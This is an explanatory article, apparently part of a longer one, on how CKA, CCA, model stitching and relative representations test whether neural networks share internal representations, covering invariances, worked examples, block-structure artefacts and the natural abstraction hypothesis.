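# Model stitching, CKA and relative representations as tests of whether different neural networks are equivalent

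## What it means to say two networks represent the same thing

Researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA), model stitching and relative representations to test whether two separately trained neural networks represent their inputs in the same way internally, which is a separate question from whether they give the same outputs. If networks with quite different designs shared an internal representation of photographs or sentences, that representation would seem to come more from the subject matter than from the design. Whether the three methods can show that two networks share a representation depends on which of several reasonable meanings of "the same" is used.

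A network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Each number a layer outputs is the activation of one unit (or neuron), and the representation at that layer is the function that maps each network input to the layer's vector of activations.

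To compare two representations, researchers run the same *n* inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each. A layer with *d* units yields an activation matrix with *n* rows, one per input, and *d* columns, one per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), defines similarity measures as functions that turn a pair of such matrices into a number. Each row must correspond to the same input in both matrices, but the columns don't have to correspond, and many measures accept matrices with different numbers of columns.

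### Networks of different design

A network's architecture, chosen before training, specifies its layers and how they connect. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, so each unit responds to a small region and the same weights apply at every position. ResNet is a widely used family of convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and at every layer mixes information among all the patches by attention, using weights that depend on the patches themselves. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

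The activations of these networks come in different shapes, so anyone comparing them has to choose what each row of the activation table represents. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with several channels (one per filter) at each. Suppose the grid is 8 by 8 with 64 channels, and the input is 10,000 images. One row per image gives a table of 10,000 by 4,096, and one row per position gives 640,000 by 64. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) uses one row per position to fit a map from one convolutional network to another. That layout works because both networks have the same grid. A transformer's patches may not line up with a convolutional grid, and a recurrent network has time steps instead of positions.

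### Why raw activations do not line up

Two networks with the same architecture, width and exactly the same behaviour can still have activation matrices that look unrelated. For example, a layer might have two units, and the next layer might compute a single number, twice the first activation minus the second. The table below gives the two units' activations for three inputs, first in the original network and then in three altered versions, each with new weights in the next layer that keep the output the same.

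| Input | Original | Units swapped | Rotated a quarter turn | Second unit × 10 | Output of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (3, 10) | 5 |
| B | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 20) | −2 |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 10) | 1 |
| Next layer's weights | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, −0.1) | |

The first units of the original and swapped networks have a correlation of about −0.76 across the three inputs, although the two networks compute the same function.

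The hidden units of an ordinary fully connected network can always be reordered without changing its output. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after it gives the same result, and the next layer's weights only have to be reordered to match. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) shows that hidden layers of *n*₁ to *n*ₗ units allow at least *n*₁! × … × *n*ₗ! such reorderings, which is 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten units. Training doesn't favour any particular order, so there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to have matching features in the same order. In a convolutional network, the channels can be reordered in the same way, but the positions within a filter cannot, because shuffling them produces a different convolution.

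Whether a network can rotate its hidden layer without changing its output depends on the nonlinearity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between the layers and compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, so rotating or stretching the hidden layer doesn't change the output. With ReLU between the layers, a network usually cannot rotate its hidden layer by changing its own weights. The rotated column above, for example, contains negative numbers, which ReLU never outputs. But the next layer begins with a weighted sum, so its weights can undo a rotation, whatever produced it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the changes that a network can absorb within its own weights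 as a group of matrices, the intertwiner group. For ReLU, these changes include reordering the units and multiplying any one unit by a positive number, as in the "× 10" column.

Stretching changes the distances between inputs, while swapping and rotating preserve them. In each of the first three versions, C is 1.4 from B and 2 from A. Multiplying the second unit by ten puts C 10 from B but still 2 from A, so C's nearest neighbour changes from B to A.

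### A ladder of equivalences

A measure of similarity therefore has to ignore some differences, and its designer chooses which. A measure is invariant to a change, such as a rotation, if applying that change to a representation leaves the score the same. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the measure then can't distinguish representations that differ only by that change. The common notions of "the same" can be roughly ordered from most to least demanding.

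| Two representations are equivalent if they have … | Differences that this allows |
|---|---|
| identical activations | none |
| equal activations up to permutation, rotation and scale | reordered units, turned axes, one common factor for all units |
| equal activations up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a constant shift) | also units stretched by unequal amounts |
| the same neighbours (each input lies closest to the same other inputs) | changes of distance that leave the nearest inputs nearest |
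| the same information about a task | different layouts, and different irrelevant details |
| the same input-output behaviour | anything inside the network |

The tests are not strictly ordered by strength, because two networks can pass the affine test and fail the neighbour test. An affine map can change which points are neighbours, as the stretched column showed.

Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore, and Klabunde and colleagues describe the main dispute. Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such a measure would judge a well-trained network and a random one equivalent when a layer has more units than there are inputs. In that case the rows of a typical activation matrix are linearly independent,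 and some invertible map turns any such matrix into any other. They also noted that linear maps affect training. For example, if an activation is ten times larger, gradient descent changes the weights applied to it at a different speed. They preferred a measure that ignores rotations but not all invertible linear maps.

According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), requiring two networks to hold the same information about a task becomes a stricter condition as the task becomes more detailed, and it is strictest when the task is to reconstruct the whole input. For less detailed tasks, two networks can both keep everything the task needs but discard different information about the rest of the input. For example, one network that tells cats from dogs might retain the colour of the fur, while another retains the furniture behind the animal.

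The three methods stand on different parts of the ladder:

- CKA tests for equality up to permutation, rotation and scale (it ignores a constant shift too), by comparing the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs.
- Model stitching tests whether a small trainable map, usually affine, is enough for the later layers of one network to do their task on the activations of another.
- Relative representations test for equality up to rotation and scale as seen from a set of chosen reference inputs, the anchors, by describing every input through its similarities to them.

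### Representational and functional similarity

CKA measures representational similarity by comparing the geometry or statistics of activations, without running the rest of either network. Stitching measures functional similarity, which Csiszárik and colleagues define by whether one network can do its task with the representations of another. Klabunde and colleagues use "functional" for the comparison of final outputs, which tests the weakest form of equivalence. Relative representations can be used to measure representational similarity, by comparing them directly, or functional similarity in Csiszárik and colleagues' sense, by passing them to another network's later layers.

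Outputs are much easier to compare than hidden activations. Each output column of a classifier belongs to a fixed class, so a comparison doesn't need to ignore rotations or reorderings, and shouldn't. A measure that ignored column order would treat a network that is certain of "cat" as equivalent to one that is certain of "dog".

Neither similarity of representation nor similarity of behaviour guarantees the other. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer could account for the whole difference. But two networks that behave alike may have quite different representations. Some of the likeness in behaviour may also be due to easy test inputs, since unusual inputs tend to bring out differences.

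Braun and colleagues show that a network can produce the right output even when its hidden representations don't reflect the structure of the task. They gave a two-layer linear network the task of placing items in a hierarchy, and found optimal weights for which the hidden representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant, with no visible sign of the hierarchy. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data determine a unique table of similarities between the inputs' hidden representations. Requiring resistance to noise in the weights also forces the network into such a solution, but requiring resistance to noise in the inputs or good generalization does not.

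Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the point to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They trained small ReLU networks from random starting weights on XOR, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. With two hidden units, gradient descent found six distinct solutions in two families, and the similarity tables of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. The two families compute different functions, which agree on the task's inputs but differ elsewhere. The researchers also gave networks a spare unit with zero outgoing weight, then copied and rescaled that unit. The spare units do not affect the output, but they enter the activation matrix and dominate it if they are large enough. By adding such units, Theiss and colleagues made networks that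 compute the same function have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, and networks that compute different functions have highly correlated ones.

The elephant and the spare units are constructed examples. They prove that function does not determine geometry, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces similar weights. If trained networks do agree in their geometry, something besides their shared function must cause the agreement. Braun and colleagues suggest that the cause is computational advantage, such as resistance to noise in the weights. Another possible cause is that the networks learn from the same world.

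### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth set out the second possibility in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth proposes that most physical systems affect distant things only through a few summary quantities. When balls bounce in a closed box, for example, chaos soon makes each ball's position unpredictable, and only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume stay predictable. The hypothesis is that such summaries are the high-level concepts people use, like "tree" or "temperature", and that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same ones.

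Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that the world can be summarized compactly (abstractability), that the summaries match human concepts (human-compatibility), and that many kinds of learner arrive at them (convergence). CKA, stitching and relative representations bear directly only on convergence, since two networks could represent a feature identically even if no human language had a word for it. Human-compatibility matters for AI safety because human goals concern things like trees and other people, and it would be far easier to specify such goals to a machine whose concepts matched human ones.

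The hypothesis also allows learners to lack some concepts. In reply to readers of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gave the example of people on an equatorial island, who may never need a concept of snow. The claim is that natural abstractions are discrete, so if two minds both have a concept of snow, it will be the same concept and not two slightly different ones. The hypothesis is therefore not much weakened if one network has a concept that another lacks, but it would be weakened much more if networks had a range of slightly different versions of a concept. A single similarity score for a whole layer does not distinguish these two cases.

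Agreement between networks of the same architecture is weak evidence for convergence. If two ResNets trained on the same images from different random starting weights (seeds) have matching representations, the convergence hypothesis could explain the match, but so could their shared architecture. A ResNet and a vision transformer have less in common, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. Comparing seeds is still useful, because if even two copies of one architecture disagreed on some rung of the ladder, there would be little hope of finding agreement there between different architectures.

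But a ResNet and a vision transformer usually share the same training images, the same labels and some form of gradient descent. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from 2026, makes this objection through an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both must swim fast, while squid, which also hunt at sea, look quite different because they have no spine. On this view, similar learners under similar pressures will converge, and the convergence may be real but still depend on features of the learners. The post's main example is image classifiers, which agree with people on ordinary photographs until someone adds a faint pattern of noise that makes the classifier report a toaster where a person still sees an apple. The humanlike concept appeared only after Fort and colleagues changed the design, training classifiers on several resolutions of each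 image at once. The alterations needed to fool these classifiers were ones that people could recognise, such as a dark contour that makes a cloud look like a mountain.

Wentworth's hypothesis covers "a wide variety of cognitive architectures", which is broader than anything a comparison of two image classifiers can cover. It also sets a weaker condition than CKA does for any one pair of networks. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the fact that two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures, and looks for conditions that guarantee one model's internal variables are a function of the other's. That function need not be a rotation, or even affine, so two networks could hold the same abstractions in this sense and still get a low CKA score. The paper nonetheless cites the success of grafting parts of one network onto another as evidence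 that modern networks largely converge, so the reliability of such experiments matters for the hypothesis.

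## How centered kernel alignment compares two sets of activations

Because the units of two networks rarely correspond, CKA compares the networks through their inputs. It measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. This doesn't require matching individual units, so the order and number of units in each network don't matter.

### From activations to a score

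Let X and Y be the two networks' activation matrices for the same *n* inputs. The calculation has three steps.

1. Center the columns. From each unit's activations, subtract their mean over the *n* inputs, so that every column sums to zero.
2. Form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the activation vectors for inputs *i* and *j*. It is positive when the two inputs move the layer away from its average in similar directions, and negative when they move it in opposite ones. Both tables are *n* by *n*, whatever the widths of the layers.
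3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products to get ⟨K, L⟩, and divide by the sizes of the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

CKA can be computed by hand for an example with four inputs. A feature here is the list of one unit's activations on those inputs. Network X has two units, with features a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Network Y also has two units, with features a and c = (1, −1, −1, 1).

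| Input | Network X (a, b) | Network Y (a, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Each feature already sums to zero, so centering changes nothing. The Gram matrices are:

```
K =   2   0   0  −2        L =   2   0  −2   0
      0   2  −2   0              0   2   0  −2
      0  −2   2   0             −2   0   2   0
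     −2   0   0   2              0  −2   0   2
```

Only the four diagonal positions are nonzero in both tables, so ⟨K, L⟩ = 4 × (2 × 2) = 16. Each table has eight entries of size 2, whose squares sum to 32, so ‖K‖ ‖L‖ = 32. CKA is 16/32 = 0.5.

Both networks put the four inputs at the corners of a square, and the two squares have the same size. The score is below 1 because input 1 lies opposite input 4 in X but opposite input 3 in Y.

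The same number comes from a second formula, which compares units instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX contains the dot product of every column of Y with every column of X. Since the columns are centered, these dot products are the covariances between the two networks' units, apart from a constant factor that cancels in CKA. XᵀX and YᵀY contain the covariances within each network.

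The formulas agree because the terms of ⟨K, L⟩ can be summed in either order, over units first or over inputs first. The entry of K for inputs *i* and *j* is the sum of XᵢₚXⱼₚ over the units *p* of X, and the entry of L is the sum of YᵢqYⱼq over the units *q* of Y. ⟨K, L⟩ is therefore the sum of XᵢₚXⱼₚYᵢqYⱼq over all *i*, *j*, *p* and *q*. For a fixed pair (*p*, *q*), the sum over *i* gives the dot product of column *p* of X with column *q* of Y, and the sum over *j* gives the same dot product. Each pair contributes the square of its dot product, so the total is ‖YᵀX‖². The same argument gives ‖K‖ = ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖L‖ = ‖YᵀY‖, so the denominators match too. In the example, a·a = 4 and the other three products are zero, so the numerator is 16. The denominator is √32 × √32 = 32.

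The second formula shows that the score can't be negative, since its numerator is a sum of squares. It also needs less computation when inputs far outnumber units. For 10,000 images and two layers of 64 units, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has 4,096.

With four inputs, 0.5 is also the lowest score two such networks can get. Centered lists of four numbers have only three independent directions, so two pairs of features must overlap. Small samples push CKA upwards, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA is unbiased.

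### Where the formula comes from

CKA began as a tool for choosing kernels. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a similarity, which must equal the dot product of some feature vectors for those inputs. Some learning algorithms use only these similarities, so they work well only if the kernel suits the task. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed a way to check this before training. They took the cosine between the kernel's Gram matrix, which contains the similarity of every pair of inputs, and an ideal matrix, which has +1 for two inputs with the same label and −1 for two with different labels.

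Their version had no centering. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) added it in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* and showed its effect with a two-point example. A fraction α of the inputs are at (−1, 0) with label −1, the rest are at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. The kernel separates the labels perfectly, but the uncentered alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 0.71 when the classes are equally common. The centered alignment is 1 for any mixture of the two classes. On a real data set called Splice, the correlation between alignment and accuracy across several kernels was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without.

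In that example, the added 1 raises every similarity by the same amount, so it gives no information about which inputs belong together. ReLU layers have a similar problem because their activations are never negative. Before centering, no pair of inputs can have a negative dot product, and the similarity tables of quite different layers can look alike.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied the centered score to neural network layers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Neuroscientists already had a similar method, representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances between the brain's responses to different stimuli. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that the two methods give identical scores if representational similarity analysis uses squared distances,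 centers the tables and compares them by cosine. Without centering, the score for three stimuli represented by two neurons can never fall below 1/3, however different the responses are.

### Changes that leave the score alone

The invariances follow from the formula. Rotating the activations replaces X by XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity, and leaves the Gram matrix unchanged because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reordering the units is a special case. Multiplying all activations by a number *s* multiplies K by *s*², which cancels against ‖K‖ in the denominator, and centering removes any constant shift. Multiplying X by a general invertible matrix A gives the Gram matrix XAAᵀXᵀ, which differs from XXᵀ by more than scale unless A is a rotation times a number or the data don't vary in the directions where A would make a difference.

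Stretching units unequally is the simplest change that affects the score. Multiplying the second unit of network X in the example by 3 gives a CKA of 10/(√2 × √82), or about 0.78, between the original and stretched versions. As the factor grows, the score falls towards 0.71. In a layer of *d* uncorrelated units with equal variance, stretching one unit by ever larger factors would lower the score towards 1/√*d*, or 0.1 for a hundred units.

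The units of a ReLU network can be rescaled in this way without changing its output, which is a reason to want a measure that ignores both rotations and the stretching of individual units. Kornblith and colleagues point out that any such measure must also ignore every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation.

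The choice is therefore between two classes of measure, and with the class CKA belongs to, networks that differ only in how they scale or copy their units can get low scores. For networks that solve the same task, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that scaling and duplication change the weight of each feature in linear CKA, while a redundant extra unit can add a new direction. When networks can't vary in these ways, equivalent networks do get a perfect score.

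### Why Kornblith and colleagues rejected CCA

Before 2019, the main alternative was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly across inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until it runs out of units. The similarity score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either set of activations doesn't change the score, because it only changes which weights produce a given sum.

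CCA's invariance to invertible affine maps seemed an advantage, since the next layer can undo such a map, and *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, recommended CCA for that reason. *SVCCA* (2017), by Raghu and colleagues, also used CCA but first discarded directions with little variance, which they found to be mostly noise. SVCCA usually keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. Because this step depends on scale, SVCCA, unlike CCA, is not invariant to every invertible affine map, as Klabunde and colleagues note.

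Kornblith and colleagues object that a measure with this invariance becomes useless when units outnumber inputs. Suppose two layers with *p* units each process the same *n* inputs, where *p* is at least *n*, and the *n* rows of each activation matrix, X and Y, are linearly independent. Adding *p* − *n* further independent rows to each gives two square, invertible matrices, X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. A measure that is unchanged by invertible maps must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third network, whatever the two layers learned.

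In the four-input example, this can happen with only three units per network. If each network's three centered features are linearly independent, they span every centered list of four numbers, so CCA finds three perfect correlations between any two such networks. More inputs would help, but Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more units than there are examples in the training set.

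Kornblith and colleagues had a second reason, which applies however many inputs there are. A measure that ignores all invertible maps also ignores how much the activations vary in each direction. They found that the directions of greatest variance (the first principal components) were similar in networks trained from different seeds. Gradient descent also learns fastest along such directions, at least in linear models. Distances between activations depend mostly on the same directions, and they are useful in practice, for example in judging whether two pictures look alike.

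### How variance weights the score

Each table of similarities can be split into independent directions across the inputs, and each direction has a variance. Write uᵢ for the directions of X and λᵢ for their variances, and vⱼ and μⱼ for those of Y. Then, up to normalization,

- CCA adds up (uᵢ·vⱼ)² over all pairs of directions;
- CKA adds up λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)².

The overlap terms are the same, but CKA multiplies each by the variance the two directions carry. In the example, the networks share feature a and differ in the other feature. Stretching the features changes how much the shared one counts:

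| X's features | Y's features | CKA | CCA (mean squared correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, c | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3a, b | 3a, c | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| a, 3b | a, 3c | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The shared direction has nine times the variance of the other in the second row and a ninth of it in the third. CCA gives 0.5 in every row because one of the two correlations is 1 and the other is 0. So two networks with a CKA score near 1 may share only one dominant feature, and two with a score near 0 may still share a low-variance feature perfectly.

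Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain this weighting in terms of decoding. They consider reading a target *z*, with one number per input, off a layer by a weighted sum of its units, with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The best readout from X is then proportional to K*z*, and the best readout from Y is proportional to L*z*. Averaging the dot product of these readouts over random targets gives ⟨K, L⟩, so CKA is the average agreement between the best readouts from the two networks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Penalizing the size of the readout instead of the weights gives CCA, and mixing the two penalties gives measures in between.

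This explains why directions with little variance have little effect on CKA. A readout needs large weights to use them. However, the random targets have the same variance in every direction and are unrelated to one another, while the later layers of a real network depend on particular features. If a task depends on a feature with little variance, two networks can represent that feature similarly and still have a low CKA.

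Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The networks' similarity tables matched best in the directions of greatest variance and much less in the others. In the layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, one for each class.

### Matching layers across seeds

To compare similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues needed a case where the right answer is known. They assumed that if two networks differ only in random seed, each layer in one should be most similar to the same layer in the other. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, to an average accuracy of 89.4%. For each layer of each copy, they found the most similar layer in every other copy and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They left out the final output layer, so a random guess would be right about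 one time in nine.

| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without normalization | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues introduced, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the layer's activations. Linear regression measures how well one layer's activations predict the other's. Both consider variance in only one network, whereas CKA weights the directions in both networks by variance. The row without normalization uses only the numerator of CKA, so a layer can score highly simply because its activations are large.

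The margin over CCA made CKA a standard method, and Williams counted more than 1,600 citations by 2025. But that margin came from convolutional networks with wide early layers, and it was much smaller in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 words and word fragments as inputs. Every measure did far better than chance. Linear CKA found the right one of 12 sublayers between 74% and 96% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded the activations. CCA's mean squared correlation did better than linear CKA at three of the four recording points, and at one of them it scored 95.2% to linear CKA's 73.6%. All these layers have the same width, and there are many more inputs than units, so the flaw in the theorem doesn't arise. CCA probably failed on convolutional networks in large part because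 their layers had many units and varied in width.

In the transformers, units in the attention sublayers have a different scale from units in the sublayers between them, which process each word separately. This difference appears in every seed. CKA detects it, but CCA can't because it is invariant to scale.

The test checks only which layer ranks first, so a measure can pass even if all its scores are too high. It also assumes that corresponding layers do the same job. This is plausible for copies of one architecture, but when architectures differ, it is not obvious which layers correspond. Researchers have since run the same test on model stitching.

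Kornblith and colleagues also tested CKA in more independent ways. They made a network eight times deeper than their basic one and found that more than half of its layers had nearly the same CKA pattern as the last layer. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. By both measures, the later layers added almost nothing. By CKA, wider networks were also more alike across seeds, with early layers converging first. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones, and both were far from untrained networks. CKA was the only measure they tried that showed an orderly correspondence between the layers of a plain convolutional network and those of a ResNet.

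### Replacing the dot product with an RBF kernel

Any other kernel can replace the dot product in step 2. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−*D*²/2σ²), where *D* is the distance between two activation vectors and σ is the bandwidth. Similarity is 1 for an input with itself and falls towards 0 as distance grows, so all pairs more than a few bandwidths apart count as nearly equally dissimilar. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a small bandwidth therefore emphasizes local structure, such as which inputs lie close together, more than the overall layout. Researchers set σ as a multiple of the median distance between activation vectors, so that the score doesn't change when all activations are multiplied by the same factor.

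The choice of bandwidth can change the RBF CKA score considerably. For networks X and Y in the four-input example, linear CKA is 0.5. RBF CKA is 0.50 at ten times the median distance, 0.52 at four times, 0.72 at the median itself and 0.998 at 0.4 times. At very small bandwidths, each input is similar only to itself, so both Gram matrices become the identity matrix and any two networks score 1. With thousands of inputs, scores also approach 1, but at smaller bandwidths, because many pairs lie much closer than the median.

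As the bandwidth σ grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². For a large bandwidth, exp(−*D*²/2σ²) is close to 1 − *D*²/2σ². Centering removes the 1, and a centered table of −*D*²/2 is identical to a centered table of dot products, so only a factor of 1/σ² remains, which does not affect CKA. Alvarez also shows that the two scores begin to differ when the bandwidth falls below about the largest distance between inputs. In experiments on small networks and twelve data sets, noticeable differences appeared almost only below that threshold. On one data set they exceeded 70% of the linear score at bandwidths of a quarter of the median distance or less, and on others they stayed small at every bandwidth.

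Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of kernel made little difference in most experiments, so they used linear CKA by default. On the layer-matching test with convolutional networks, RBF CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time at a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance, as often as linear CKA. Its accuracy was 99.1% at 0.4 times the median distance but fell to 80.6% at 0.2. Williams notes that a linear kernel is the most common choice among practitioners.

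## What inflates and distorts CKA scores

Two networks can get a high CKA score without having learned much in common, or a low one even though they work in much the same way. The cause may be the activations themselves, the inputs the researcher chose, the width of the layers or the number of layers compared.

### One direction, or a few inputs, can decide the score

CKA weights each shared direction by its variance, so one strong shared feature can outweigh many differences. In the four-input example, tripling the shared feature a in both networks raised the score from 0.5 to 0.99, and multiplying it by 10 raises the score to 0.9999. Features b and c remain uncorrelated, and later layers can still read them.

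In a trained network, a few inputs may be enough to create such a direction. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used CKA to compare every layer of a ResNet with every other layer of the same network. In wide or deep ResNets, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations according to CKA. They called this run the block structure because it appears as a bright square on a heatmap of the scores. It depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. Small networks have no block when trained on CIFAR-10, but they develop one when trained on smaller data sets.

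Inside the block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, and successive layers share it. When a single direction carries nearly all the variance of both layers, CKA is close to the squared cosine between their dominant directions, and whatever else the layers represent hardly affects the score. But the block differs quite a lot between copies of the network that start from different seeds.

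Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked for the images behind the dominant direction. Most test images had small values along it, but a small group had values orders of magnitude larger. In one 164-layer ResNet these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in a copy trained from another seed they had white ones. To check that the colour was responsible, the researchers repeated an image's top left pixel over the whole picture. Solid blue pictures produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs did, and solid white ones produced much smaller activations. The second network showed the reverse pattern. When the researchers removed the 10% most dominant images and recomputed CKA, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was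 enough.

The high scores within a network therefore came mostly from a minority of images that had very large activations in layer after layer, and they give little information about how those layers represent the other images. Between networks trained from different seeds, the same effect lowers the score because the dominant images differ, and it would do so even if both networks represented all the other images the same way. *Contravariance Theory* proves a general result of this kind, first for representational similarity analysis and then for linear CKA. The part of a layer's geometry that is irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison so completely that networks with equivalent functions appear arbitrarily different.

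For a trained network, the simplest remedy is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations. Changing the kernel is not enough, since Nguyen and colleagues also saw blocks with RBF and cosine kernels, although the linear kernel gave the strongest ones. Researchers who control the training can also prevent the block from forming. Penalizing the first principal component whenever it exceeded 20% of a layer's variance removed the block without losing accuracy, and randomly changing the colours of training images weakened it. The penalty and other methods that reduced the block, such as starting from a pretrained network, also made networks from different seeds more alike. Training therefore produced some real disagreement between seeds, which CKA magnified. This evidence comes from large networks trained on small image sets, and Nguyen and colleagues left language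 models for later work.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how much damage such displaced inputs can do. Take the centered activations of one layer and make a copy. In the copy, add the same vector, of length *c*, to the activations of some of the inputs, and leave the others alone. As *c* grows, CKA between the original and the copy tends to

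ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/V × √D

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs that stay in place, m is the average of their activation vectors, and V is the average squared length of all the activation vectors. D is the layer's effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. D equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one has nearly all the variance. The formula does not depend on the direction of the shift.

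The score drops because a large enough shift makes the copy's table of similarities depend only on which inputs moved. CKA then compares the detailed original table to one that only divides the inputs into two groups.

Moving one input far away is a special case, because centering makes it equivalent to moving all the others. Suppose the layer has an effective dimension of 100, and the input is one of 10,000 and has an activation vector of average length. The limit is then about 0.0001 × 1 × 10 = 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs have identical activations in both tables. With only four inputs, each one makes up more of the table, and the limit for moving input 1 of network X is 0.47.

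If the next layer's weight vectors are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, the shift does not change that layer's weighted sums.

Davari and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial and real activations. They drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and 10,000 more from a copy of the cube whose center lay 1.1 away along one axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. The distances within each cube stayed the same and the cubes remained separated, but linear CKA between the original and the moved points fell below 0.2. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, where it did not change. That narrow bandwidth matched layers less reliably in Kornblith and colleagues' tests.

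The real activations came from the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The activations for one class were moved in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved versions fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image had a similar effect, but only at a much greater distance.

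They then deliberately changed a trained network's CKA scores. They trained it further to keep its outputs close to the original outputs while pushing the CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen target. The original network classified 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

| Target for the scores between layers | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layer as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
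| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

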